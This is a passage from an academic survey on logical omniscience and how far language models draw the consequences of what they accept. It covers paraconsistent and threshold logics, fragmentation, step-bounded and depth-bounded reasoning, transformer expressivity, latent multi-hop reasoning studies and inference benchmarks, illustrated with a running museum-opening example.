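The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a different solution in 1948, modeled on a discussion in which each participant is consistent but the participants disagree with one another. A statement belongs to the discussion if at least one participant holds it. So p and "not p" can both belong, but "p and not p" cannot, because nobody holds it. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom developed a similar idea in *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1979). They superpose several consistent worlds and count a statement as true in the superposition if it is true in at least one of those worlds.

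If we treat the tourist's two sessions as participants, the museum inference works again when one session contains both p and the museum rule. Then q belongs to the discussion, whatever the other session contains. But if p appears only in one session and the rule only in the other, q need not belong. Whatever follows classically from a single accepted statement is still accepted, but the step from two accepted statements to their conjunction is not valid, and neither is any inference that needs both statements.

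This approach works better for contradictions between sessions than for contradictions within one. If a model asserts p on one page and denies it on the next, we have to split the session into smaller consistent parts, and the logic does not determine where to split it. Belnap's values don't require splitting the session, but they make the museum inference invalid in every case.

### Acceptance by threshold

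A threshold for acceptance, like the one in the definition of effective inference closure, has a similar effect. Suppose a reasoner accepts any statement with a probability of at least 0.9, and so accepts ten independent claims that each have a probability of 0.95. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so she does not accept their conjunction. Anything that follows from a single accepted claim is at least as probable as that claim, so she accepts it too. The set of statements she accepts is therefore closed under inferences from one premise, but not under inferences from several.

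With 45 such claims, the probability that all are true is just below 0.1, so she also accepts that at least one is false. This is a version of the preface paradox, described by David Makinson in 1965, in which an author believes every sentence in her book yet writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 makes the conflict sharper. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If a reasoner accepts every statement whose probability meets some threshold, and that threshold is 0.999 or lower, she accepts for each ticket that it will lose, and also accepts that one ticket will win. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because we can always add more tickets. One common response is to let the reasoner accept each statement without accepting their conjunction.

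In *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments*, Skovgaard-Olsen (2017) instead uses Brandom's distinction between commitments that a person acknowledges and commitments that follow from them to try to resolve the preface paradox without revising logic. The distinction fits the museum example well, since a model can be committed to q without acknowledging it. But a tester still needs to describe which commitments the model acknowledges, and a threshold is useful for that.

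If a model answers every question in a list in each of a hundred runs, and never contradicts itself within a run, the shares of runs in which it affirms each statement obey the laws of probability. If we accept only the statements it affirms in every run, the accepted statements are closed under classical logic. If we accept any statement it affirms in at least one run, we get Jaśkowski's model of a discussion. We can also set a threshold between these extremes and accept the statements whose share of runs reaches it. Then p and "not p" can both be accepted only if the threshold is no higher than 0.5, but three statements that cannot all be true can be accepted at thresholds of up to two thirds. If we ask each question in a separate session, none of this is guaranteed, and the model may affirm "p and q" more often than p.

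The threshold justifies only some failures. The probability that a conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. If p and the museum rule each have a probability of 0.95, q has a probability of at least 0.90. A reasoner could then hesitate about q at a threshold of 0.92, but she could not reasonably say that the museum is open. With ten premises at 0.95, the lower bound falls to 0.50, so caution about the conclusion is much easier to defend.

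### One believer with several bodies of information

The alternative to weakening logic is to suppose that the two sessions draw on different bodies of information, each coherent. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) models an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and allows the clusters to contradict one another. Philosophers call this fragmentation. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different beliefs guided him on different occasions, and he never put all three together. Stalnaker's separate belief states, each logically perfect, are fragments in the same sense.

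Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a theory of decisions. They want to explain why it is reasonable for Dr Watson to look at a note containing the answer to a hard logic problem when he has seconds to solve it before a bomb explodes. Standard decision theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, so Watson should already be certain of the answer and has nothing to gain from the note.

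They also explain why we cannot require one set of probabilities to respect obvious inferences and allow it to violate the others. If A obviously entails B, a competent agent should consider B at least as probable as A. If B obviously entails C, the agent should also consider C at least as probable as B, and therefore as A. The same reasoning applies along any chain of obvious steps, however long, even if A does not obviously entail the last statement in it. Bjerring found a similar difficulty with complete impossible worlds.

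Elga and Rayo therefore represent an agent by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of choice with the probabilities available for it. The agent should maximise expected utility according to the row that applies. An invented table for the museum example might look like this, on the assumption that the museum is always open on other days:

| Task | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
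| Answering a question about opening hours | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Suggesting an itinerary | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Say that a visit is worth 10 if the museum is open and −5 if it is closed, and that a walk in the park is worth 4. The visit has an expected value of −3.95 under the first row, so the model should recommend the park. Under the second row, the visit is worth 6.25, so the model should recommend the museum. Each choice is rational given the information available for it, even though the model has the museum rule and would state it if asked. Two rows can also represent the contradiction about Monday, with one giving p a high probability and the other a low one.

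To avoid omniscience within a row, Elga and Rayo require logical competence only for the sentences that the agent is attending to. In their example, a bet costs Watson £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is built from S, "it is sunny", and W, "it is windy", and amounts to "S and W, but not both", though Watson does not see this at first. As he attends to one part after another, he learns how each depends on its components, and every row of his table is updated with what he has learned. Eventually the sentence has a probability of 0 throughout the table, and he declines the bet.

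This requirement can still be too demanding. Elga and Rayo discuss Sinan Dogramaci's example of a poker player who thinks about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The probabilities are 4/52 and 13/52, with 1/52 for the ace of hearts, so the player must assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". Reasonable people may not do that at once. Elga and Rayo accept that the model is a simplification and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious would be messy.

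### When different answers indicate divided beliefs

Fragmentation is a natural explanation for prompt-dependent answers because all sessions with a model use the same weights, but the context determines how the model uses them. A model that fails to apply a rule in an itinerary may still apply it when asked a different question, so the failure does not show that the model lacks the rule. Fragmentation could also lead a model to price the same bet differently under different prompts. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) makes a similar point about chess. If he overlooks an easy checkmate, it is hard to say which impossible situation he thought he was in. He finds fragmentation more promising because his problem was access to what he knew.

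However, not every inconsistency is evidence of fragmentation, which predicts that answers change systematically with the kind of task. Suppose the model outputs "Monday" in 60 of 100 fresh sessions and "not Monday" in the other 40, all with the same prompt. The task is the same each time, so it can't explain the difference in the answers. The variation could come from sampling from a single set of probabilities.

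It would also count against the account if the model kept saying "open" when p, the museum rule and the question were all in one short prompt. All the relevant sentences would be in view, and Elga and Rayo require a competent agent to respect the obvious connections between them. We could save the account by adding a row for that exact prompt, but Elga and Rayo mention the worry that a table with very specific rows merely lists the agent's dispositions and explains nothing. A tester can check for this by building the table from some prompts and using it to predict the answers to others.

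*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, the way a thinker processes representations. The two are hard to tell apart when a model answers correctly only after writing out its reasoning. The extra text may have made the museum rule accessible, or the rule may already have been accessible and the model needed more computation to apply it. Putting the rule in the prompt and having the model answer without reasoning first would help distinguish these possibilities.

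In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) argue that omniscience fails for three reasons, one of which is fragmentation. The second is topic. They define the content of a statement by what it is about as well as by the worlds where it is true, so a person can know that 113 guests attended a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime. The third is that new knowledge can destroy old knowledge. Beth knows a theorem because her reliable tutor told her, and falsely believes a second theorem because her professor told her. When she proves that the two are incompatible, she reasonably stops believing the first. A model that withdraws p after seeing new information may be doing the same, and in that case dividing its beliefs into fragments would misdescribe the change.

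### A language model as the source of truth values

Belnap's computer needs a source of information about which statements are true. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model as that source. They use one prompt to test whether the model can verify a simple claim and another to test whether it can refute the claim. They repeat each prompt and take the majority answer. The pair of results determines the claim's value, which is "both" if the model verifies and refutes it. A separate program then does the logical reasoning.

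The program uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is stricter than first-degree entailment and does not allow the step from p to "p or r", because r may introduce something that p is not about. Each half of the pair can also be undefined if the model fails to give a usable answer, so the pair has nine possible values.

Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoning remains sound, meaning that whatever the program derives follows in the logic, and complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows. The proof depends on storing the model's first verdict on each claim, so that the value cannot change during a derivation. The stored verdicts are then an ordinary assignment of values. Any assignment could have been stored this way, so the theorem would also hold for a model that answered at random. Allen and colleagues test the quality of the verdicts separately.

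The tests used 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, which contains short factual ones. Six language models judged whether the answers were correct. The three larger ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the claims. They could do neither for about 11 per cent. Contradictions like the one between the tourist's two sessions are thus common under this protocol, although the rates differed greatly between developers. In one comparison on SimpleQA, the GPT models gave contradictory verdicts on 59 per cent of claims and the Claude models on about 20 per cent. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

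The verdicts that remained after asking both questions were also more accurate. On SimpleQA, the larger models scored 0.74 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 when they had to answer "true" or "false" directly. But the 0.74 covers only the 58 per cent of claims on which the two verdicts agreed, while the 0.66 covers all of them, so the models may have set aside the harder claims. The comparison shows that disagreement between the prompts is a useful reason to abstain, but not that asking both questions makes the models better at judging any individual claim.

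In a further demonstration, Allen and colleagues gave the program 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, with some deliberate errors among the rules. One false rule was that drugs in Valium's class are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions, including one about Valium, and continued to reason without deriving arbitrary conclusions. The Valium contradiction was between the false rule and GPT-4o's answers, not between GPT-4o's own answers, since GPT-4o both refuted the derived claim and failed to verify it.

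*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) argues for a continuous alternative to Belnap's four values, in which a statement gets separate numbers for truth, falsity and indeterminacy, and all three can be high at once. These numbers can record degrees of conflict, which Belnap's values cannot, but they still need to be tested against what the model goes on to accept.

The work by Allen and colleagues has limited bearing on which consequences a language model draws, because the model supplies verdicts on simple claims and the program draws the inferences. We can learn from it how often a model accepts contradictory statements, but not whether the model itself reasons in a paraconsistent logic.

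### Every weaker logic has its own closure

Each of these approaches keeps only some of the inferences that an omniscient reasoner makes. In the table below, "discussion" means accepting any statement that appears in at least one consistent session, and the threshold applies to probabilities.

| Inference | First-degree entailment | Analytic containment | Discussion | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
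| from "p and q" to p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| from p to "p or r" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| from p and q, separately, to "p and q" | yes | yes | no | no |
| from p and "not p or q" to q | no | no | no | no |
| to "r or not r", from nothing | no | no | yes | yes |

An agent who reasons according to any of these columns must accept everything that the column's remaining rules yield, however long the derivation. Levesque's agents, for example, explicitly believe everything that follows from their explicit beliefs in first-degree entailment, and Sedlár and Vigiani report that critics have objected to this. *A Nonstandard Approach to the Logical Omniscience Problem* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1995) uses possible worlds that obey a nonstandard propositional logic, and an agent who believes whatever is true in all of those worlds is still a perfect reasoner in that logic.

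This can be as unrealistic as classical omniscience. Suppose an agent accepts twenty statements of the form "a or b", each about different things. There are 1,048,576 ways of choosing one part from each statement, and in first-degree entailment it follows that all the parts are true in at least one of these choices. An agent in Levesque's logic who believes the twenty statements also believes the "or" statement that lists every choice. Giving up the rule that combines separate beliefs into a conjunction does not help if someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic as a single long statement, because all their classical consequences follow from that one premise. Hawke and colleagues point out that a person can know such a conjunction of axioms and still not know a difficult theorem that follows from it.

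Fragmentation has the same problem inside each fragment, unless something like Elga and Rayo's restriction to the sentences in view limits what the agent can infer. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* objects more generally that most theories of limited reasoning still assume a final state in which the agent has made all the permitted inferences. These theories allow fewer conclusions but don't account for the effort of reaching them.

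## Inference limited by steps and computation

A reasoner can accept every rule of classical logic and still miss consequences, because applying the rules takes work and she stops before finishing. A program that generates proofs is a simple example. Bjerring and Skipper point out that such a program reasons classically throughout, so calling it omniscient in some weaker logic gives the wrong reason for the consequences it misses.

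The computer scientist Kurt Konolige proposed an early model of limited deduction in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and developed it in his Stanford thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). In the model, an agent has initial beliefs, written in an internal language, and a process that deduces further sentences from them, but not necessarily every sentence that follows. Suppose the only rule is modus ponens. If the agent believes that today is Monday and that the museum is closed on Mondays, it concludes that the museum is closed. If it believes that the museum is closed on Mondays and sees that the museum is open, it never concludes that today is not Monday, because that takes a different rule.

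This agent misses some consequences of its beliefs, but it has no time limit. Given a chain of a thousand conditionals, it believes the last conclusion as readily as the first. For this reason, *Reasoning Situated in Time I* includes Konolige's model, which allows an agent almost any rules, among the theories that assume a final state of reasoning.

### Reasoning that takes time

In that article, the computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis propose "step logic", which tracks an agent's conclusions as they change and has no final state. At each step, the agent applies all its inference rules once to its beliefs from the previous step, and may also make new observations. Suppose an agent believes at step 1 that today is Monday, that if today is Monday the museum is closed, and that if the museum is closed the cloakroom is closed. It concludes at step 2 that the museum is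 closed, and at step 3 that the cloakroom is closed. If the tourist needs an answer at step 2, the agent can tell him that the museum is closed, but not yet that the cloakroom is.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis separate the agent's own logic from an outside theory that describes the agent. For the simplest version, they show that the outside theory determines whether the agent believes any given sentence at any given step.

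In more elaborate versions, the agent also reasons about the time its reasoning takes. At step 5 it believes that it is step 5, and at step 6 it has to drop that belief. It can notice its own ignorance only after a delay, so at step 5 it can conclude at most that it lacked a certain belief at step 4. A list of everything it did not know at step 5 would be infinite, and each entry would itself be new knowledge. A default rule such as "if I had no report of a closure a moment ago, the museum is open" has to allow for this delay. The agent can also detect a direct contradiction among its beliefs and try to repair it, using the same process that produces its other conclusions.

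Later versions are called active logic, which the University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* describes as a kind of step logic. In the version Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis present in *Thinking takes time*, each reasoning step uses some of the available time.

### What an agent can reach in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper fix a set of rules and a number n, and call a consequence trivial if the agent can derive it with at most n applications of the rules. Their agent must be able to infer the trivial consequences of her beliefs when a question prompts her to, but she doesn't have to believe them all already. They write Bq for "the agent believes q" and ⟨n⟩Bq for "the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning".

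The formal model builds on impossible worlds. Suppose the only world the agent leaves open is an impossible one whose list contains just p and the museum rule. She does not believe q, but one use of modus ponens adds q to the list. In general, ⟨n⟩Bq holds if every world she leaves open either contains q or can be extended to contain q in at most n steps of inference.

Their main theorem adds the steps for each premise to the one for the inference. If a reasoner can believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two, she can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. Step logic gives a smaller number because it counts rounds and applies all the rules at once in each round. If p is available after one round and the conditional after two, q is available after three. The difference can be much larger. Joining eight statements with "and" takes seven applications of a rule but only three rounds, which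 produce four pairs, then two groups of four, then all eight. A claim that a reasoner can manage "three steps" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether a step is one application of a rule or one round.

### Why limited closures are not transitive

Logical consequence is transitive (if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A), but reachability within a fixed number of steps is not. If B is m steps from A and C is n steps from B, the theorem guarantees only that C is within m + n steps of A, which may exceed the agent's limit. In the museum example, an agent with a limit of one step can get from p to q and from q to r, but not from p to r.

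Bjerring and Skipper use an agent like this to argue against Jago, who holds that it is never determinate that a rational agent has missed a particular trivial consequence. Their artificial agent believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. The agent believes only the sentences we gave it, so we know it has missed p₂, even though it would answer correctly if asked about p₂.

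The order of two questions in the same session can also change the measured closure. If a tester asks the museum agent about the museum before she asks about the cloakroom, the agent adds q to its beliefs, and r is then only one inference step away. This is a reason to ask each question in a fresh session.

In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Rasmussen claims that we cannot expect the knowledge of an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle, except the trivial one that she knows what she knows. She can still be a competent reasoner, since she may be able to make many inferences that she has not yet made.

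### Temporary assumptions and depth

A long chain of conditionals is tedious but not difficult, while some short proofs are difficult because the reasoner must temporarily assume something she does not know. Counting steps would rank the chain as harder than any short proof. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013), in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, instead measure difficulty by how many temporary assumptions a proof needs at the same time.

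They describe an agent by an information state, which gives a sentence the value 1 if she has the information that it is true, 0 if she has the information that it is false, and no value if she has neither. These values must fit the truth tables for "and", "or", "if" and "not". If any one table leaves only one possible value for a sentence or one of its immediate parts, the state must include that value. A sentence is a depth-0 consequence of some premises if it is true in every information state where they are true.

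An agent accepts the premises "p or t" and "not p", where t is "today is Tuesday". The second premise makes p false. A true "or" statement has at least one true part, so t is true. The agent has assumed nothing beyond the premises, so t is a depth-0 consequence.

Now suppose the museum is closed on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the agent knows only that today is one of the two. The premises are "p or t", "if p then q" and "if t then q". In classical logic q follows, but no truth table fixes a new value here. "P or t" is true, yet either part could still be true or false, and the same goes for the parts of both conditionals. To make progress, the agent has to consider two cases:

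1. Suppose p. Then q follows by modus ponens.
2. Suppose "not p". Then t follows, as in the previous example, and q follows from t.

One of the two suppositions must be right, and q is true in both cases. D'Agostino and colleagues call what the agent supposes "virtual information", because her premises do not determine it. This proof needs one assumption at a time, so q is a depth-1 consequence.

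The basic definition repeats this step for larger k. A is a depth-k consequence of a set of premises if A follows at depth k − 1 both when we add some sentence B to the premises and when we add "not B" instead. Usually B must be one of the sentences from which the premises and the conclusion are built. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, in a stronger version of the system, allowing every sentence of the language as an assumption and as an intermediate conclusion makes depth 1 equal to the whole of classical logic.

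With the restriction, a program can decide whether A follows at any fixed depth k in time that grows no faster than N^(k+2), where N is the combined size of the premises and conclusion. For N = 100, that is on the order of a million operations at depth 1 and a hundred million at depth 2. Every classical consequence appears at some depth, because an agent who makes an assumption about each atomic sentence in turn has worked through the whole truth table.

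Depth-0 consequence is transitive and includes inferences through chains of conditionals of any length. But no sentence follows at depth 0 without premises, so a depth-0 reasoner accepts a logical truth only if she can derive it from her premises. She also cannot infer "it is not the case that today is neither Monday nor Tuesday" from "today is Monday or Tuesday", although the two are equivalent.

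Wording can also matter by supplying an assumption that the reasoner needs. The depth-0 reasoner cannot derive that the museum is closed from the two-day premises. But if we add "the museum is open", she derives that today is not Monday and not Tuesday, which contradicts "p or t". So she can reject the false answer even though she cannot derive the true one. A language model with the same limit might fail when asked whether the museum is closed, but succeed when asked to check the claim that it is open.

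Above depth 0, the basic version is generally not transitive. For example, we can add to the two-day premises that it will rain or snow, that the guided tour is cancelled if the museum is closed and it rains, and that it is cancelled if the museum is closed and it snows. The agent can infer at depth 1 that the museum is closed, by considering Monday and Tuesday separately. Given that the museum is closed, she can infer at depth 1 that the tour is cancelled, by considering rain and snow separately. But she cannot infer the cancellation from the premises alone at depth 1, because assuming a day does not settle the weather, and assuming that it will rain, or that it will snow, does not settle whether the museum is closed. She has to make an assumption about the weather within an assumption about the day, which requires depth 2.

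D'Agostino and colleagues define a stronger version that lets the agent keep an intermediate result. Once she has derived q under each assumption about the day, she records q, drops the assumption and moves on to the weather. The tour is then a depth-1 consequence. She can always reuse results that belong to the set of sentences she may consider, which restores a limited form of transitivity. Compared with the weaker version, this is like working something out on paper instead of in one's head.

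Depth limits can also affect degrees of belief. In *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022), a limited reasoner may give "today is Monday or Tuesday" a value that differs from the sum of her values for Monday and Tuesday, although today cannot be both. Her values approach ordinary probabilities as the depth increases. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines a similar hierarchy of depth limits for sentences with "all" and "some".

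### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the internal representations of all the tokens in the context in parallel. One forward pass therefore resembles a fixed number of rounds in step logic, with a lot of computation in each round.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Their theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold circuit of constant depth can decide anything that such a transformer can decide in one forward pass. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, some of which can check whether enough of their inputs are on, and constant depth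 means that the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

A prompt may contain many conditionals, only some of which lead from p to the statement in question. Checking whether a chain connects the two is like checking whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that constant-depth circuits cannot solve this problem for inputs of every length. If they are right, every transformer of this kind gets some sufficiently long chains wrong when it has to answer in a single pass. All these chains are at depth 0, so an inference that D'Agostino and colleagues count as easy can still be too long for a forward pass.

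A few more layers can let a transformer follow a much longer chain of conditionals. With modus ponens alone, a chain of eight conditionals takes eight rounds. A reasoner who joins neighbouring conditionals in pairs, so that "if a then b" and "if b then c" become "if a then c", reduces the chain to a single conditional in three rounds and then needs modus ponens only once. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that transformers can find such chains if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

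A chain of thought adds passes instead of layers. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cites Merrill and Sabharwal's result that it makes a transformer strictly more expressive. Their paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), shows that the gain depends on how much the model may write:

- If the number of written fragments grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight.
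- If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could check in one reading.
- If it can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

The second and third results assume small changes to how a standard transformer normalises its internal numbers. The third covers depth-k consequence for every fixed k, but not all of classical propositional consequence unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

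These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, so a model may fail at problems well within the limit. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without bound. The two museum statements are very short, and the theorems do not rule out a transformer combining them in one pass.

Højer argues that the training objective is to match the training text, which doesn't require the model to respect logic. He proposes measuring how closely a model follows a logical rule. A model follows a rule up to an error δ if it gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the premises are in the context. If the protocol samples the continuation directly, an error of at most 0.1 for modus ponens means that each conclusion of a single application is in the model's effective inference closure at a threshold of 0.9.

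He concludes that language models perform statistical inference and do not reason. His argument shows that training does not guarantee consistency. But he describes a language model mathematically as a process whose next state depends only on a finite current state, and this also describes a proof generator running on a computer with finite memory. We therefore cannot determine from the description alone which rules a trained model follows.

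### Combining two known facts without writing

The simplest way to test inference within a forward pass is to give a model a question whose answer depends on two facts and let it write only the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, without writing his name, and then identify his mother.

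Yang and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on about 45,000 prompts of this type. To test the first step, they checked whether mentioning the song strengthened the internal signs of the singer's name. To test the second, they checked whether strengthening those signs brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. For some types of question, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only the first step improved with model size.

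A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. If the song and the mother's name often appear together in the training text, a model can connect them without going through the singer. In a second study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could answer by guessing. They counted only cases where the model knew both facts separately. The best models combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the unstated middle item was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. The ability evidently depends on the subject matter, so an average over all questions would hide most of this variation.

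In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans ruled out shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional facts. They then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. The models could answer with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance if the two facts came from separate training documents, but they succeeded if the facts had appeared together in training or were both in the prompt. The result for separate documents is a clear failure of transitivity, because the models had learned the connections from A to B and from B to C, and could combine them in writing, but could not get from A to C without writing out the intermediate step.

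The result turned out to be less general than the title suggests. In a revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni and colleagues reported that models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary training. They warned that artificial training can make models look less capable than they are, and that shortcuts can make them look more capable. Newer models also do better on real facts. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in a post that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered more than half of his two-step questions without written reasoning, and a smaller share of his three-step questions. The early failures are therefore evidence about particular models and kinds of facts, and do not establish a fixed limit on transformers.

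### Why the allowed reasoning belongs in the result

In the experiments with invented facts, the model inferred C with a chain of thought but not without one, even though the weights, facts and questions were the same. Whether C was in the closure therefore depended on the elicitation protocol.

A model that writes down q before reaching r resembles Bjerring and Skipper's agent when it answers a question about the museum before one about the cloakroom. It also resembles the agent of D'Agostino and colleagues when she records an intermediate result. A tester who wants to know what follows from A alone therefore has to decide whether the model's intermediate sentences count as part of the test or as additions to A.

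Errors can accumulate in written reasoning. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a chain of a hundred steps is entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. The text may also not show which inferences the model made. Højer mentions an experiment by Stechly and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning text that did not make sense still improved performance on certain tasks. A correct answer after a chain of thought shows that the model reached the conclusion under that protocol, but not that each written sentence was a step towards it.

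A usable report of a model's closure must include the maximum length of the reasoning and whether the model could reason in text that the service does not display. Asking the model to "answer immediately" is not enough to prevent reasoning if the service lets it think first. Testing each question at several maximum lengths also helps. If the model produces q even when it must answer at once, but produces r only when it may write a few sentences, the tester learns how much more computation r requires. With only one setting, she could not tell whether the model fails to draw an inference or needs more steps to reach it.

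## Testing rules of inference by asking the model

The most direct way to test whether a language model uses a given rule of inference is to get it to accept the premises and then ask about the conclusion. For example, modus tollens leads from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". To test it, a tester asks the model whether the museum closes on Mondays and whether it is open today. If the model says yes to both, she asks whether today is Monday. A single correct answer may be luck, so she repeats the test with trains, races and made-up words instead of the museum.

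Models failed some early tests of this kind. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues, describes a question-answering model called Macaw that answered "yes" when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but "no" when asked whether a magpie has wings. In 2021 Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, a system to repair such conflicts. It stored a model's answers to many questions, and a separate program reversed answers that conflicted with the others.

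Most recent tests instead put the premises in the prompt and ask whether the conclusion follows. This makes it easy to produce hundreds of instances, but a model can correctly judge an argument valid without accepting its premises or asserting its conclusion. A model that passes may still tell the tourist to visit the museum on a Monday.

### The baseline, and the difference between "no" and "can't tell"

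A model may affirm a conclusion from general knowledge, so a tester needs its answers without the premises as a baseline. A simple illustrative measure is the share of affirmative answers with the premises minus the share without them, averaged over all instances of a rule. The studies below use other measures. In the following invented results for the question "Is the museum closed today?", model A scores 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54.

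| Responses out of 100 | Closed | Can't tell | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, without the premises | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| Model A, with the premises | 84 | 10 | 6 |
| Model B, with the premises | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Model C, with the premises | 50 | 2 | 48 |

Models B and C affirm the conclusion equally often, but B mostly fails to draw it, while C often denies it. Only C regularly contradicts what it has accepted. The wording of the question can hide this difference. If the question is "Can we infer that the museum is closed?", the answer "no" means that the conclusion does not follow, and the museum could still be closed.

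The measure has two weaknesses. If a model already affirms a conclusion 95 per cent of the time, the premises can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, so good test items have conclusions that the model would not otherwise accept. Also, the museum rule contains the words "the museum is closed", which may make that answer more likely even if the model makes no inference. A fallacy in almost the same words is a useful control. The premises "if it is Monday, the museum is closed" and "today is not Monday" imply nothing about whether the museum is closed, so a rise in "closed" answers would come from the wording.

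### Results for individual rules

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether one statement can be inferred from others. The inference patterns they tested included modus ponens, modus tollens and the fallacies that resemble them, so a model that always said "yes" would do badly overall. They wrote one example of each pattern by hand, used language models to produce 19 more, and corrected these where necessary. They also made 20 versions with nonsense words, such as "flugel" and "blimmed", so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world.

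No model scored above 90 per cent on the inferences whose status is uncontroversial when it had to answer at once. Llama 3.1 405B scored 89.5, GPT-4 Turbo 87.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.3, while several small models scored about 50, the level expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score rose from 79.7 to 88.7 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The rate at which models answered "yes" to ordinary instances of a rule correlated strongly (0.85) with the rate for nonsense instances, which suggests that the answers depended largely on logical form. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

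The word "probably" makes the same rules harder. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives accuracies for each rule:

| Inference | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| from "if p then q" and "probably p" to "probably q" | yes | 0.695 |
| from "if p then q" and "probably not q" to "probably not p" | yes | 0.547 |
| from "probably both p and q" to "probably p" | yes | 0.695 |
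| from "probably p" to "p might be true" | yes | 0.743 |
| from "probably p" and "probably q" to "probably both p and q" | no | 0.428 |

Models do much worse on modus tollens than on modus ponens, as people often do. The last row covers inferring a conjunction from its parts, which also fails for a reasoner who accepts any statement whose probability is above a threshold. Models answered these questions correctly less than half the time.

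Not all of this reflects how well the models reason. The benchmark counts "uncertain" as wrong, reads only the first fragment of each answer, and leaves no room for a chain of thought. Many models also strongly favoured one answer. For modus ponens with "probably", a model's accuracy differed by 0.45 on average between questions where the right answer was "yes" and those where it was "no". Such a gap comes mostly from a tendency to give the same answer, and it can make models look better or worse at applying a rule than they are.

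### Syllogisms with implausible conclusions

People often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, a kind of content effect. Dasgupta and colleagues reported it in language models in 2022, and Eisape and colleagues found similar biases in 2024. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) still found a significant belief bias in most of the models tested.

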